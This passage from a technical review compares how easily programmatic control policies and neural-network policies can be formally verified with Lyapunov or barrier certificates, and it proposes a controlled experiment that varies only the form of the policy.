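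Exact proofs are also easier to obtain for programs. In tests by Cao and colleagues, SMT solvers took only 1.65 seconds on average for the polynomial systems. Li and colleagues exclude a small region around the target, where their neural V is not exactly 0, so they do not prove convergence.

Newer work is closing this gap. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) builds the network so that V is always positive away from the target, which leaves fewer conditions to check. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal outside the small region and a linear approximation inside it to prove that a neural policy stabilizes a magnetically levitated ball.

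The advantages of programs depend on their being short. A neuron that computes max(0, z) is a small program, "if z ≤ 0 return 0, else return z". Forty such neurons allow up to about a trillion combinations of branches, although many may be impossible. A written program with hundreds of branches, such as the one Chen and colleagues verified, has the same problem and is hard to read. High-degree polynomials also take a lot of computation to verify.

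*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes methods that replace a trained certificate with a simpler network before verifying it. Programmatic policies rely on the same kind of simplification.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only the form of the policy. Wang and Zhu used different verifiers for programs and networks, and trained only the programs against a verifier. Li and colleagues compared two verifiers, but only on networks. The unicycle experiment by Chaudhury and colleagues comes closest. It used one verifier for a linear policy and a network, and the verifier could prove only the network safe. But the experiment covered a single task, and the linear policy had no branches.

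A fair test would give the program and the neural network the same dynamics, initial states, unsafe states and type of certificate. It would train both against the verifier, with the same limit on total time for training and proof. The main result would be the share of initial states that each proof covers. Repeating the test on programs with more branches and networks with more neurons would show the size at which each becomes too hard to verify.

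Using the same verifier for the program and the network would hide part of the program's advantage, because exact polynomial solvers can handle many programs but few networks. The test would therefore need a second round, with the same time limit, using the best available verifier for each policy.
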